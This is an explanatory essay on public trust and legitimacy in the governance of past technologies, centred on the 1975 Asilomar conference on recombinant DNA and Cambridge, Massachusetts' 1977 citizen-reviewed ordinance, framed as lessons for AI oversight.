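# How earlier technologies won or lost public trust, and what that means for overseeing AI

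## What do trust and legitimacy mean, and how can they be judged in past cases?

Public trust in technology is people's willingness to rely on the scientists, companies and officials who control things the public cannot check for itself. Several powerful technologies have needed this trust since the Second World War. The United States launched its Atoms for Peace campaign for civilian nuclear energy in 1953, and biologists met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 to discuss the safety of genetic engineering. Embryo research, genetically modified food, new medicines and mass air travel each raised arguments about who should decide and whom to believe. Some of these technologies became part of ordinary life, while others still meet opposition decades later.

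Advanced AI is now on this list. AI oversight consists of the laws, agencies, outside evaluators and company procedures meant to keep AI safe and answerable to the public. Most of it is only a few years old, and the people who design it often use the earlier cases as models or warnings. But to draw a lesson from Asilomar about winning trust, they need to know what winning trust means and what evidence could show that it had happened.

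### One passenger, four words

A passenger boarding a plane cannot examine the pilot or the engines, and she cannot change her mind once the doors close. By boarding, she shows *acceptance*, which means using a technology or not opposing it, whatever one thinks of those in charge. *Trust* is her willingness to rely on a person or body she cannot check, in the belief that it is competent, honest and well-meaning. *Trustworthiness* is whether the airline actually has those qualities, whatever she believes. If the aviation authority cancels her flight because of ice, she may think the decision absurd. The authority still has *legitimacy* in her eyes if she believes that it had the right to decide and that the pilot would be wrong to take off anyway. *Durable legitimacy* is legitimacy that outlasts accidents, scandals and changes of government.

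A passenger's boarding pass is weak evidence that she trusts the airline. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness "to be vulnerable to the actions of another party", whether or not one can monitor or control that party, and distinguishes it from cooperation. People cooperate with those they distrust when they have no alternative, or when somebody stands ready to punish bad behaviour. A passenger who flies because the ferry takes three days has accepted aviation without trusting the airline. One who flies because she knows that inspectors would ground a careless airline trusts the inspectors, and may not trust the airline much. Even with oversight, people still have to decide whether to trust the overseer.

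Many frequent flyers never think about whom they are relying on. Mayer and colleagues call this state confidence, a term from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann. A person with confidence considers no alternatives and so never knowingly takes a risk. People can presumably use a technology this way for years, until a crash makes them ask whom they depend on.

In this model, trust depends on a person's general readiness to trust others and on beliefs about the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill within a particular domain, so the passenger may trust the pilot to land in fog but not the airline to find her suitcase. Benevolence is a wish to do her good for reasons other than profit. Integrity means keeping to principles that she finds acceptable. An airline that always put profit first would be consistent but would still lack integrity in her eyes. A serious lack of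 any one of these can undermine trust, as when a well-meaning pilot cannot fly.

Mayer and colleagues expect the importance of each factor to change over time. At first, people have little evidence of the other party's benevolence, so they rely on its reputation for integrity. Benevolence matters more as the two sides deal with each other. They offered these ideas as propositions to be tested, and they built the model for two specific parties in an organisation, such as a manager and an employee. Applying it to a nation and its nuclear regulator goes beyond that purpose. The model still helps to sort complaints, because "they don't know what they're doing", "they're only in it for the money" and "they lied to us" call for different remedies.

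### Why more trust is a poor aim

The philosopher Onora O'Neill objects to politicians who want to "rebuild trust". In *What we don't understand about trust*, O'Neill (2013) calls more trust "a stupid aim" and argues for aiming at trustworthiness instead, because sensible people want to place their trust where it is deserved. A passenger who trusts an airline that skimps on maintenance, for example, is worse off than one who stays at home. O'Neill applies the same standard to auditors in her Gresham College lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, where she dismisses any form of audit that encourages trust in the untrustworthy.

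Trustworthiness may not bring trust. Brennan (2026), in *Nuclear Power*, applies O'Neill's ideas to the nuclear industry and concludes that audit can build trustworthiness without necessarily building trust, partly because each new layer of procedure makes it harder to see who is accountable. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, add that groups with a history of suffering discrimination may reasonably distrust signals that satisfy everyone else. A historian may therefore find that a body was trusted without deserving it, or that few people trusted a body that did deserve it, so a high poll rating is not by itself a success.

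### Where legitimacy comes from

Trust concerns whether a body will do its job well. Legitimacy matters most when people think it has done the job badly, or at least not in their favour. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf holds that arguments for legitimacy must establish a moral duty to obey collective decisions even when they go against one's own preferences. His *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (1998) finds two sources for this duty in Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government by the people and for the people. Rules have input legitimacy (by the people) when they express what the governed want, and output legitimacy (for the people) when they solve problems that people could not solve alone. Our passenger's aviation authority has input legitimacy if an elected parliament created it and can change it, and output legitimacy if planes rarely crash.

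Input and output legitimacy can conflict. Seeking agreement from everyone affected strengthens input legitimacy but may prevent any effective decision. Majority rule gets more done, but Scharpf thinks the minority has reason to go along only if the majority gives some weight to the minority's welfare, which requires a shared sense of being one people.

Vivien Schmidt, a political scientist who studies the European Union, uses the term "throughput" for what lies between input and output. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, defines it as how a body works from day to day: whether it is efficient, accountable, open about its information and willing to hear those its decisions affect. An aviation authority does well here if it publishes its accident reports and keeps its inspectors independent of the airlines. Schmidt (2019), in *Is there a deficit of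 throughput legitimacy in the EU?*, argues that good results can make up for little public participation, and the reverse, but even excellent procedure cannot make up for a lack of either. Corrupt or incompetent procedure, however, damages both input and output legitimacy. Her example is the European Commission under Jacques Santer, which resigned in 1999 over nepotism and abusive contracts. The scandal obscured its real achievements, such as progress on enlarging the Union. This is only one illustration of a theoretical claim, and the Commission is unusually remote from voters.

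Scharpf and Schmidt mostly ask what would justify authority. The psychologist Tom Tyler studied whether people in fact believe authority is legitimate, which is the sense of legitimacy that matters for history. He interviewed 1,575 randomly chosen Chicago residents by telephone in the spring of 1984, and 804 of them again a year later. According to Tyler, speaking on a University of Virginia School of Law podcast, whether people see the law as legitimate affects their obedience as much as whether they expect punishment. That belief depended heavily on whether the police and courts had followed fair procedures, not only on whether people got the outcome they wanted. Legitimacy is a large practical advantage, because rules that people obey only while an officer is watching are expensive to enforce. The evidence comes from what residents of one city told interviewers, and Tyler could examine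 dealings with the authorities only for the smaller number who had had any. Experiments that set fair procedures against favourable outcomes test the idea more sharply.

### Is trust easier to lose than to win?

Most people would say that trust is easier to lose than to gain, and the best-known evidence comes from the psychologist Paul Slovic. In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, Slovic (1993) argued that fights over risk are a side effect of participatory democracy rather than a result of public ignorance, and that social and technological changes amplify them in ways that steadily destroy trust. He asked 103 college students to imagine a large nuclear power plant in their community and to rate how much each of 45 invented news items would raise or lower their trust in its management. Bad news affected their ratings much more than good news did, a pattern Slovic called the asymmetry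 principle. The finding rests on students' guesses about their own reactions to imaginary headlines, and nuclear power was already controversial in America by then.

Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004) addressed that last weakness in *Trust, the asymmetry principle, and the role of prior beliefs*. They surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food and again found that bad news weighed more. But the British public already leaned against the food, so the result could mean either that bad news carries more information or that people believe whatever fits their existing view. The answers mostly supported the second explanation. Respondents with firm opinions, for or against, interpreted events to suit those opinions, and only people in the middle still gave bad news extra weight. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002), which reports two surveys on nuclear power and the food supply,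 also gives evidence that people's initial trust matters as well as the kind of news they hear.

An accident affects people's trust differently depending on their existing views. Settled supporters tend to explain it away, settled opponents feel vindicated, and undecided people shift their views. New technologies are probably the most vulnerable to losing trust after an accident, because few people have made up their minds about them.

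### Does trust cause acceptance, or follow from it?

If a survey shows that passengers who trust the aviation authority are also the happiest to fly, trust may have made them willing, or it may be a by-product of liking planes. *The Effect of Social Trust on Citizens’ Health Risk Perception*, a study of people living with a petrochemical complex, sets out the first explanation as a "causal chain" in which trust lowers the danger people perceive, and lower perceived danger leads them to accept the technology. Under the second explanation, a passenger who loves flying because it takes her on holiday may think well of everyone connected with it, including inspectors she has never heard of.

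In a 2005 paper on genetically modified food, Poortinga and Pidgeon asked whether trust in regulators leads people to accept a technology or follows from their acceptance of it. Laux and colleagues, who draw on that paper, report that trust in institutions and acceptance of risk are strongly correlated, but that there is evidence for causation in both directions and the matter is not settled. If trust comes first, a regulator must earn it before people will take up the technology. If acceptance comes first, people will judge the regulator by the technology's results and their general attitude to it, however well the regulator is designed.

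The case for trust coming first is strongest where somebody else controls the danger, as with a plane passenger. *Acceptable risk as a psychological judgment*, a 2026 paper, argues that trust shapes people's sense of the hazard from the outset in such situations. The 2004 survey supports the opposite view. People who had made up their minds about genetically modified food judged news about it accordingly, as one would expect if attitude drives trust. Trust and acceptance are also not always linked. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2020) lists several studies in which people who trusted scientists and regulators were more accepting of genetically modified food. Yet in its own June 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans, trust in the organisations that develop and manage AI did not predict support for developing it.

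This makes it hard to draw simple lessons from history. If a country had a respected nuclear regulator and many reactors, the public may have respected the regulator because it already liked the reactors. The order of events helps a little, since a regulator that gained standing before opinion warmed is more likely to have helped change it than one that gained standing afterwards. Comparing how one public treated two technologies in the same period also helps, but neither method is conclusive.

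### Four tests of durable legitimacy

Trust is hard to judge in retrospect, so it makes sense to look at how arrangements for governing a technology held up. Four questions, devised for this reference as a working tool, can be asked about each past case. The twenty-year figure is a round number.

1. Did the arrangement last about twenty years? That is usually long enough for governments to change and for the founders to retire.
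2. Did it survive a serious accident or scandal? An arrangement that never met one is untested, which is different from having passed.
3. Did those who lost the argument still accept its right to decide? This is Scharpf's duty to obey, seen from the losing side.
4. Did those who bore the risk accept it, and not only those who gained? The people living beside a power station and the people buying its electricity may give different answers.

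None of these four tests shows whether the arrangement was trustworthy. A sloppy regulator could pass them all through luck and secrecy, so a historian has to check its safety record separately.

### What the evidence can hide

Historians answer such questions mainly from polls, votes, sales, protests and lawsuits. Polls look the most direct, but their results depend heavily on wording. In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, 41% of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in "tech companies" to manage AI, but respondents had less confidence in every individual company it named. People also endorse things in the abstract. Ipsos' *GM Food* reports that 79% of 1,363 people interviewed in Britain in 2003 agreed that organisations separate from government were needed to regulate GM food. That doesn't show whether they would have eaten it under such a regulator. Brennan warns that polls, consultations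 and citizens' juries can all give extra exposure to people who are already engaged.

Unlike a poll, a vote is binding. But in an election, voters also consider other issues, such as taxes and schools, and even a referendum on the technology alone shows only who won, not whether the losers accept the result.

Sales measure acceptance but are poor evidence of trust because, as Mayer and colleagues noted, people without alternatives cooperate anyway. For example, full planes to an island with no ferry are weak evidence that passengers trust the airline. Buyers may also not know what they are buying, as when a food has no label. The use of public services is even weaker evidence, since citizens often have to use and pay for them whatever they think.

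Protests show how strongly some people feel, but not how many agree. Where nobody protests, people may be content or may have given up. Lawsuits require money and a recognised legal ground, so people who object to a power station outright may end up arguing in court about a missing environmental study. Still, people who sue concede that the court has the right to decide. If they lose and obey the ruling, that is better evidence of legitimacy than most polls.

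## Did the Asilomar conference win public trust in genetic engineering?

In the early 1970s molecular biologists learned to join DNA from one organism to the DNA of another. The product, recombinant DNA, was the first form of genetic engineering, and its inventors were also the first to warn about it. They stopped some of their own experiments in 1974 and met at Asilomar in February 1975 to decide how to start again. The meeting has since become the standard example of self-regulation, in which the people doing the work write and apply the rules for it. The rules lasted, but the claim that the meeting also won the public's trust is much weaker, because about five years of public quarrelling immediately followed.

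### Why the scientists stopped

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a student of the biochemist Paul Berg at Stanford University, told a summer course in New York that she planned to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*. The virus, SV40, causes tumours in hamsters, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, telephoned Berg to object. He feared that an escaped bacterium might carry tumour genes into people. Berg consulted his colleagues and postponed the experiment.

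Nobody knew whether the danger was real. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recalls that several million people had received polio vaccine containing SV40. About 100 scientists reviewed the evidence in January 1973, at an earlier and smaller Asilomar meeting, and found no sign of extra cancers among the recipients. Donald Fredrickson was not a neutral observer, because he directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, for most of the controversy.

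The question became urgent in June 1973, when Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, told a conference in New Hampshire that he and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had joined genes using a single enzyme. The enzyme leaves sticky ends on any DNA it cuts, so pieces from different organisms will join up. Berg's own method had been slow and difficult, and he said the new one "made it possible for anybody to do anything", according to *An Absolute Good?* (2025), a history of the affair in the magazine *Distillations*. The participants voted to alert the National Academy of Sciences, and their letter appeared in *Science* that September. The Academy asked Berg to form a committee.

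In July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, known as the Berg letter, asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974). One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from tumour viruses, or other animal viruses, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The eleven signatories admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They asked NIH to appoint a committee to write guidelines and called for an international meeting of "involved scientists", a choice that largely determined who would attend.

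Everyone observed the pause even though nobody could enforce it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. David Baltimore, one of the signatories, put aside his own polio studies. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a case study for an AI safety institute, lists the size of the field and the cooperation of funding bodies among the factors that seem to have mattered. But some people in Europe suspected that the Americans had collected the first interesting results and were now stopping everyone else from catching up, according to the Zürich biologist Charles Weissmann, quoted in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025).

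### A meeting by invitation

About 150 people came to Asilomar in the last week of February 1975. Berg asked for suggestions but made the final choice of whom to invite himself. He invited about 90 Americans and 60 people from twelve other countries, nearly all of them leading molecular biologists. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they filed no stories until the conference ended, and a few lawyers spoke. Nobody attended as an organisation's delegate, so laboratory technicians, environmental groups and people living near the laboratories had no representatives.

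Science for the People, an organisation of politically radical scientists, sent the Asilomar conference an open letter whose signatories included bacterial geneticists. They doubted that molecular biologists could regulate this work wisely on their own, and they wanted the pause in research to continue until the public had a say. The conference never formally discussed the letter. Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, describes the disagreement behind it. Radical scientists of the period wanted the public to help decide which research should go ahead. Reformist scientists also favoured open discussion, but thought experts should take the lead on policy because only they could weigh the risks. The organisers of Asilomar acted in line with the reformist view.

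Grace reports that they also explicitly excluded military uses and social questions, such as the genetic engineering of human beings, from the agenda. Cobb (2025) reports in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* that the Soviet Union had just begun a secret biological weapons programme, and that members of its delegation at Asilomar were involved in it. Biological weapons had seemed a settled matter because a recent treaty banned them.

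Money hardly came up either. Stanford had applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) notes that Berg knew about the application before the meeting. Cobb writes that the news horrified Berg, and that self-regulation would have looked self-serving if the patent had become known. Anyone who trusted the scientists in March 1975 therefore did so without knowing about the application, which bore directly on their integrity.

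For three days the scientists gave technical talks and argued about dangers that none of them could measure. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA and had signed the Berg letter, now wanted the pause to end without detailed rules. On the last evening Alexander Capron, a law professor, told the audience that it was "not competent to judge the risk-benefit ratio of experiments", which was a decision for society. Another lawyer, Roger Dworkin, went through the lawsuits that might follow an accident and suggested that the secretary of labor might end up writing the rules. According to Fredrickson, the lawyers' talks made the scientists determined to close ranks.

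The organisers wrote a statement overnight, and Berg called for a show of hands on it as the lunch bell rang. Cohen protested that he could not support a statement whose wording he had not seen. Only four or five people voted against it.

### Matching the barrier to the risk

The agreement rested on the principle that the more dangerous an experiment might be, the stronger its containment must be. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published this principle in June 1975 in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*. Physical containment keeps organisms in the laboratory with safety cabinets, air locks and careful technique. Biological containment relies on bacteria too feeble to survive outside the laboratory. Each can partly make up for the other, so a researcher with a weaker bacterium may be able to use a simpler room.

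Suppose a researcher wants to cut up all the DNA of a mouse and insert the pieces at random into *E. coli*, without knowing what they contain. Berg and colleagues thought DNA from warm-blooded animals was more likely than other DNA to contain viruses harmful to humans, so they asked for "moderate risk" containment, the second strictest of their four levels. She should wear gloves when handling infectious material, transfer samples inside a safety cabinet and keep the room at low pressure so that air leaks in rather than out. She must also use a bacterium shown to grow poorly outside the laboratory. If she used frog DNA, she could do without the low-pressure room, provided she chose the safest bacterium available. Once she had purified a mouse gene and knew that it did something harmless, she could work with it under the lighter rules as well.

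Some experiments looked too dangerous for any laboratory of the time. Scientists were not to clone toxin genes, for example, or DNA from highly pathogenic organisms. Berg and colleagues conceded that their risk estimates were intuitive, and they expected to revise them up or down as evidence came in.

### From a scientists' statement to federal rules

NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee first met the day after the conference and adopted the statement as interim rules. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* gives an insider's account of what followed. The committee, which at first consisted of fourteen scientists, finished draft guidelines in December 1975. Fredrickson then invited scientists and public representatives to criticise the draft, sent their questions back to the committee and issued the guidelines on 23 June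 1976. The committee also added two lay members that year, a professor of government and a bioethicist.

The guidelines set four levels of physical containment. P1 was the ordinary standard of a hospital microbiology laboratory. P2 added safety cabinets for certain operations, and P3 required air to flow into the laboratory. At P4, scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets. The guidelines also set three levels of biological containment, EK1 to EK3. For EK1, researchers used K-12, a harmless laboratory strain of *E. coli*. For EK2 and EK3, they had to weaken the strain further, for instance by making it sensitive to sunlight or dependent on nutrients that are scarce in nature, and then prove to NIH that it died outside the laboratory. Every type of experiment had a required level of both physical and biological containment.

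This step gave the rules some input legitimacy, in Scharpf's terms, because a public agency had issued them after listening to outsiders. The conference could not provide this. However, the announcement by NIH (1976) covered only its own laboratories, grantees and contractors. Other federal agencies that funded research soon adopted the guidelines too, but a company that paid for its own experiments could ignore them.

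### Sixteen bills and no law

Senator Edward Kennedy, a leading voice on health policy, had already objected to the scientists' approach. In 1975 he called their effort commendable but inadequate because the issues went far beyond their technical competence, and said they "were making public policy" and "making it in private" (Stilgoe, 2023).

Soon after the guidelines appeared, Kennedy and Senator Jacob Javits urged President Gerald Ford to make sure all researchers followed them. That summer the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier work at Harvard and MIT while a board of residents studied it, and other towns and states later passed their own rules. In 1977 a federal committee recommended a national law to cover private industry. Members of Congress introduced sixteen bills that year. One proposal would have punished violations of the NIH guidelines with fines of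 up to $50,000 and prison. Kennedy's own bill would have set up an eleven-member commission, with a majority of non-scientists, to license laboratories.

More than 100 witnesses testified, but none of the bills reached the full House or Senate. Members disagreed about the details, and scientists lobbied hard. Berg told Congress that governing the content and methods of research would stifle the creativity that had produced the technique. The danger also seemed smaller by then. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, experts agreed that K-12 was harmless and that foreign DNA could not make it cause disease. By February 1978 Berg could point to more than 250 studies with no sign of harm. Kennedy withdrew support for his own bill, and the push for legislation faded.

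Private companies therefore had no legal duty to follow the NIH guidelines. In January 1980 NIH began a voluntary scheme that let companies register experiments while it protected their trade secrets, and many took part. NIH was also loosening the rules. In December 1978 it lowered the containment required for most experiments and exempted the safest ones, and in 1980 it moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level. According to Distillations, the guidelines became optional in 1981, but Talbot, an NIH official writing in 1983, states that they still bound every institution with NIH funding. Talbot's account seems more reliable.

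The advisory committee continued after the dispute ended. From 1978 it had 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about subjects such as law, the environment or public attitudes. Anyone could propose a change to the guidelines, and the committee debated each proposal in an open meeting. By 1990 it was discussing whether doctors could insert recombinant genes into patients as part of cancer research. In July 1996 NIH announced plans to abolish the committee and transfer approval of gene therapy to the Food and Drug Administration (NIH, *Recombinant DNA Research*, 1996). By November it was proposing instead to keep a smaller committee of 15.

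### Trust, or acquiescence?

Participants mostly defend what they did. Baltimore told Distillations that he and his colleagues had all concluded that things would have been much worse without the conference. Good evidence supports them. Scientists in a competitive field publicly gave up months of work before any accident had happened. In Mayer and colleagues' model of trust, such a sacrifice is a reason to believe in someone's benevolence. The first press reports were also respectful.

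The containment was useful too. Guttinger (2017), in *Trust in Science*, describes it as a two-step strategy in which barriers first create a safe space, and researchers then use it to find out how dangerous the organisms are. By 1983 thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant clones, and Talbot reported no demonstrated hazard. Guttinger is more cautious about the wider technology, because some scientists still doubt that contained experiments can settle whether engineered organisms are safe outside containment.

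Critics think the meeting delayed conflict but served the public badly. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, accepts that this kind of self-regulation may secure "public acquiescence" in the short run, which would be acceptance without trust, but holds that it has since bred "reactive distrust". Shobita Parthasarathy, who studies science policy at the University of Michigan, gave a talk summarised in the Ford School of Public Policy's *Parthasarathy speaks at AAAS Annual meeting about Asilomar's legacy* (2025). She argued that Asilomar reinforced scientists' habit of relying on technical knowledge to settle controversies. Questions about who would own the technology, or what it would do to farming, were left out. Yi places the sociologist Sheldon Krimsky among those who found the meeting too technocratic.

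Lawyers spoke at Asilomar and journalists listened, so the Ford School's summary is not quite right that the agenda was narrow because only scientists attended. But Capron made much the same argument to the scientists that Parthasarathy makes now, and they voted the next morning regardless. Berg's later explanation also supports the critics. Guttinger quotes him as writing that researchers "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". If so, they restrained themselves partly to keep the public out.

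The strongest reason to doubt that the meeting itself won trust is that years of conflict followed it. Fredrickson, who admired the meeting, wrote that half a decade of recriminations passed before science and society patched up their relationship. Opponents went to court to stop the research, and towns held angry hearings. In March 1977 the MIT biologist Ethan Signer said on television that the real issue was "whether we should do this stuff in the first place". The organisers had kept that question off the agenda two years earlier.

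The controversy died down at about the time NIH let non-scientists into its committee and the experiments turned out to be safe, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The bills' failure is weak evidence of public trust, because scientists had lobbied against them. Bills and hearings also don't measure what most Americans thought.

Hurlbut's long-run claim is also hard to establish. Later distrust of biotechnology had many possible causes, and showing that Asilomar was one of them would require a comparison with a country whose public had a say from the start. The narrower criticism, that the organisers chose which questions counted, is much better supported.

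Of the four tests of durable legitimacy, the arrangement does best on endurance. The federal committee was still operating after twenty years and five presidents, and laboratories around the world still follow the biosafety levels that grew out of it. The arrangement faced no serious accident in its early years, but it survived a breach when researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the rules in the commercial race to clone the insulin gene.

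Those who lost out at Asilomar were divided in their views of it. Watson had voted no and in 1977 still called the conference "hopelessly overblown", but scientists had observed the pause he came to regret. Outside critics never agreed that scientists had the right to decide alone. Cambridge and several other places nevertheless wrote the NIH guidelines into their own law, accepting the scientists' rules but not their right to the final say. People living near the laboratories, who bore the risk, fared worst at first. Nobody represented them in 1975, and it was 1978 before NIH required every local biosafety committee to include two people from outside the institution to represent the surrounding community.

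From this record, Asilomar appears to have done more to make genetic engineering trustworthy than to win public trust in it.

### Asilomar fifty years on

Scientists have copied the format many times, including for AI in 2017. The historian Luis Campos and the bioengineer Drew Endy organised an anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, and tried to answer the complaint about who had attended the original conference. About 300 people came from six continents. Cobb, who attended, met campaigners for and against genetically modified crops, Indigenous people defending the biodiversity of their regions, artists, and younger researchers, who made up a fifth of the meeting.

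Too many interests were represented for participants to agree on a single statement, so they drafted nearly 30 "entreaties", or earnest requests for consideration, and discussed them online for weeks. The organisers published every entreaty that at least 10 per cent of attendees, or about 30 people, endorsed. Twenty-seven met that threshold, according to both Cobb and Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. They cover topics including biological weapons, the release of engineered organisms into the environment and "mirror life", meaning microbes built from mirror-image molecules, against which humans might have no defence. Nobody at the meeting debated the modification of human embryos, and participants said little about experiments that make viruses more dangerous in order to study them, though the organisers had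 proposed that topic.

The low threshold let minorities be heard, but an entreaty could appear even if nine in ten attendees did not support it. Making Science Public's August 2026 blog post, *Asilomar 1975 and 2025*, identifies another difference. In 1975 the scientists promised to restrain themselves, and NIH could turn that promise into a rule. The signatories of an entreaty ask others to act, so they commit themselves to nothing and give a regulator nothing to adopt. The post also describes the public as mostly an audience on both occasions.

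Voluntary restraint has also become harder to maintain. Participants in 2025 discussed Evo 2, an AI model trained on genetic sequences. Its developers had left out the sequences of viruses known to infect humans, but within a month of publication a user had put them back and posted the result online. In 1975, by contrast, a researcher who ignored the pause would have had to answer to a small profession and, in most American laboratories, to the agency that funded the work.

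## Why did the city of Cambridge write its own rules for genetic engineering, and what came of them?

Cambridge, Massachusetts, a city of about 100,000 people, is home to Harvard University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In 1976 its council let people who were not scientists judge whether recombinant DNA research should go ahead near their homes, which the organisers of Asilomar had avoided. A board of residents studied the question for about four months and approved the research with conditions, which the council made law. Cambridge is now often cited as an example of public participation, and in support of the more surprising claim that strict rules can attract an industry.

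### How a laboratory became a city matter

In early 1976 Harvard was planning to build a P3 laboratory, one containment level below the strictest, according to *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025), a history of biotechnology regulation around Boston. That February the university placed a short classified notice in the *Cambridge Chronicle* for a public meeting about "renovating" space in its Biological Laboratories. The notice mentioned tumours and viruses but not recombinant DNA, and few people came. Some of Harvard's own biologists thought the laboratory would be unsafe, and one said he would move his offices if the university built it. These biologists invited a city councillor, Barbara Ackermann, to watch a Harvard committee review the plan. On 8 June the *Boston Phoenix* ran a cover story headed "Biohazards at Harvard".

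One of Mayor Alfred Vellucci's secretaries spotted the story. Vellucci knew no molecular biology, but he had been picking fights with Harvard for years and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard to solve the city's parking problem. He also had better reasons to care. His voters lived in industrial East Cambridge, where residents had long resented other people deciding where to put hazardous work, and he suspected that his father had died of a disease caught on the job. The *Phoenix* quoted Daniel Branton, chairman of Harvard's biohazards committee, asking why anyone should worry about Cambridge in particular, since if an organism escaped, "we might as well be talking about the world".

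Vellucci held hearings on 23 June, the day NIH issued its guidelines, and on 7 July. He opened by asking the Harvard delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning abbreviations, according to the transcript in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk*. Then he asked whether the work would be safer in a P4 laboratory far from any town, and recalled waking one morning as a boy to find millions of dead fish in the Charles River. The scientists at Asilomar had treated risk as something to manage inside the laboratory. Vellucci's approach was theatrical, but by talking about sewers and neighbours he made the risk a question of public health, over which Massachusetts towns had long had wide legal powers.

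The council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" halt to P3 and P4 experiments and asked the city manager to set up a review board. The Boston chapter of Science for the People, which opposed the research, complained in the group's *Current Opinion* (1976) that experiments at lower containment levels could continue and that Harvard's representatives had chosen the speakers on both sides. The halt lasted longer than three months, and The Economist's *One city's concern* (February 1977) put the total delay at seven.

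Robert Neer, who later chaired the city's biohazards committee, told Cambridge Day (2026) that residents took the scientists' willingness to stop as an admission of guilt, reasoning that "where there's smoke, there's fire". A voluntary pause can apparently reduce trust in scientists as well as build it.

### A board without scientists

In a letter to the council, the city manager, James Sullivan, proposed a panel of ordinary residents who would study the question and recommend a decision (City of Cambridge, 1976). He rejected a panel of supporters, opponents and a few neutral citizens because he thought the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. At a press conference he called that idea a "debating society", as Cramer reported in *Sullivan Names Nine Residents To Sit On DNA Review Panel* for the student newspaper *The Harvard Crimson*. He also rejected a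 panel of biologists and geneticists. The matter had reached the city because scientists disagreed, and he doubted that he could find experts who had not already made up their minds. Another problem he mentioned was that scientists with an interest in the research would be controlling it.

The nine members of the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board included a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board of directors, a structural engineer, a public health nurse, a community activist from East Cambridge's citizens' committee, and an infectious disease doctor. None was a research biologist. Sullivan had picked the members himself, and they included the city's health commissioner and two former councillors, so they were not a cross-section of the city. Not all of the members were neutral. According to Scheffler, Sheldon Krimsky, who taught at Tufts University and later wrote a history of the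 controversy, was aligned with Science for the People.

The board's task was to advise the health commissioner on whether P3 research might harm public health in Cambridge, and it had no power to decide the matter itself. It could ask Harvard and MIT for laboratory plans and for reports from their biohazards committees, hire consultants with Sullivan's approval, and answer questions from residents. Sullivan gave it two months, but members met twice a week for about four months, hearing both sides as a jury would. The biologist Phillip Sharp also hosted them at MIT and explained what researchers there planned to do. "I think we built a relationship," Sharp recalls in *From Controversy to Cure*. He was not a neutral guide, since he went on to co-found the biotechnology firm Biogen.

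The board saw itself as a citizens' court and wanted proof "beyond all reasonable doubt" that the research was safe for the city. It can hardly have applied that standard literally, because it let the work go ahead behind extra barriers even though, as The Economist reported, it had concluded that neither the risks nor the advantages were properly known. It set aside the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering as outside its remit, which left unanswered some of the questions that Asilomar's organisers had excluded. But it insisted that the "inner circles of the scientific establishment" should not settle the balance of risk and benefit alone. The members also saw an advantage in their ignorance of laboratory life, because they had felt no temptation to go easy on universities that might lose grants or staff.

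The board's members, including Krimsky, reached a unanimous verdict that impressed scientists on both sides. Dalton reported in *DNA, Eventually*, from the council meeting in January 1977, that George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, praised the board's "sober judgement", and that his colleague Matthew Meselson, who supported the research, was also impressed. Vellucci was not impressed, and he asked to extend the halt by another 90 days but got 30.

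### What the ordinance added

On 7 February Vellucci moved to ban the research. When that failed, he joined the other eight councillors in passing the board's recommendations, then filed an affidavit to record that he still opposed them. Ackermann, who had steered the measure through, thought a ban would not work because scientists would carry on "in their basements in Belmont", a nearby town, according to Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research*.

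The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) applied the NIH guidelines to every recombinant DNA experiment in the city. Private companies now had to follow them too. The ordinance then added to the guidelines:

- Laboratories had to write a safety manual, train all their staff and report any unusual illness among them to the health commissioner.
- Each institution's own biohazards committee had to include technicians and at least one outsider whom the city's health board had approved.
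- Researchers in a P3 laboratory had to use weakened bacteria of at least EK2 standard.
- They had to test the new organisms for resistance to common antibiotics and try to find out whether any had colonised a worker's gut.
- Nobody could do work that needed more containment than P3 with EK2, which ruled out P4 experiments entirely.

A standing Cambridge Biohazards Committee would review proposals and visit laboratories. The city could fine violators $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close their facilities. If NIH lowered the containment level required for an experiment, researchers in Cambridge still needed the committee's approval before lowering theirs.

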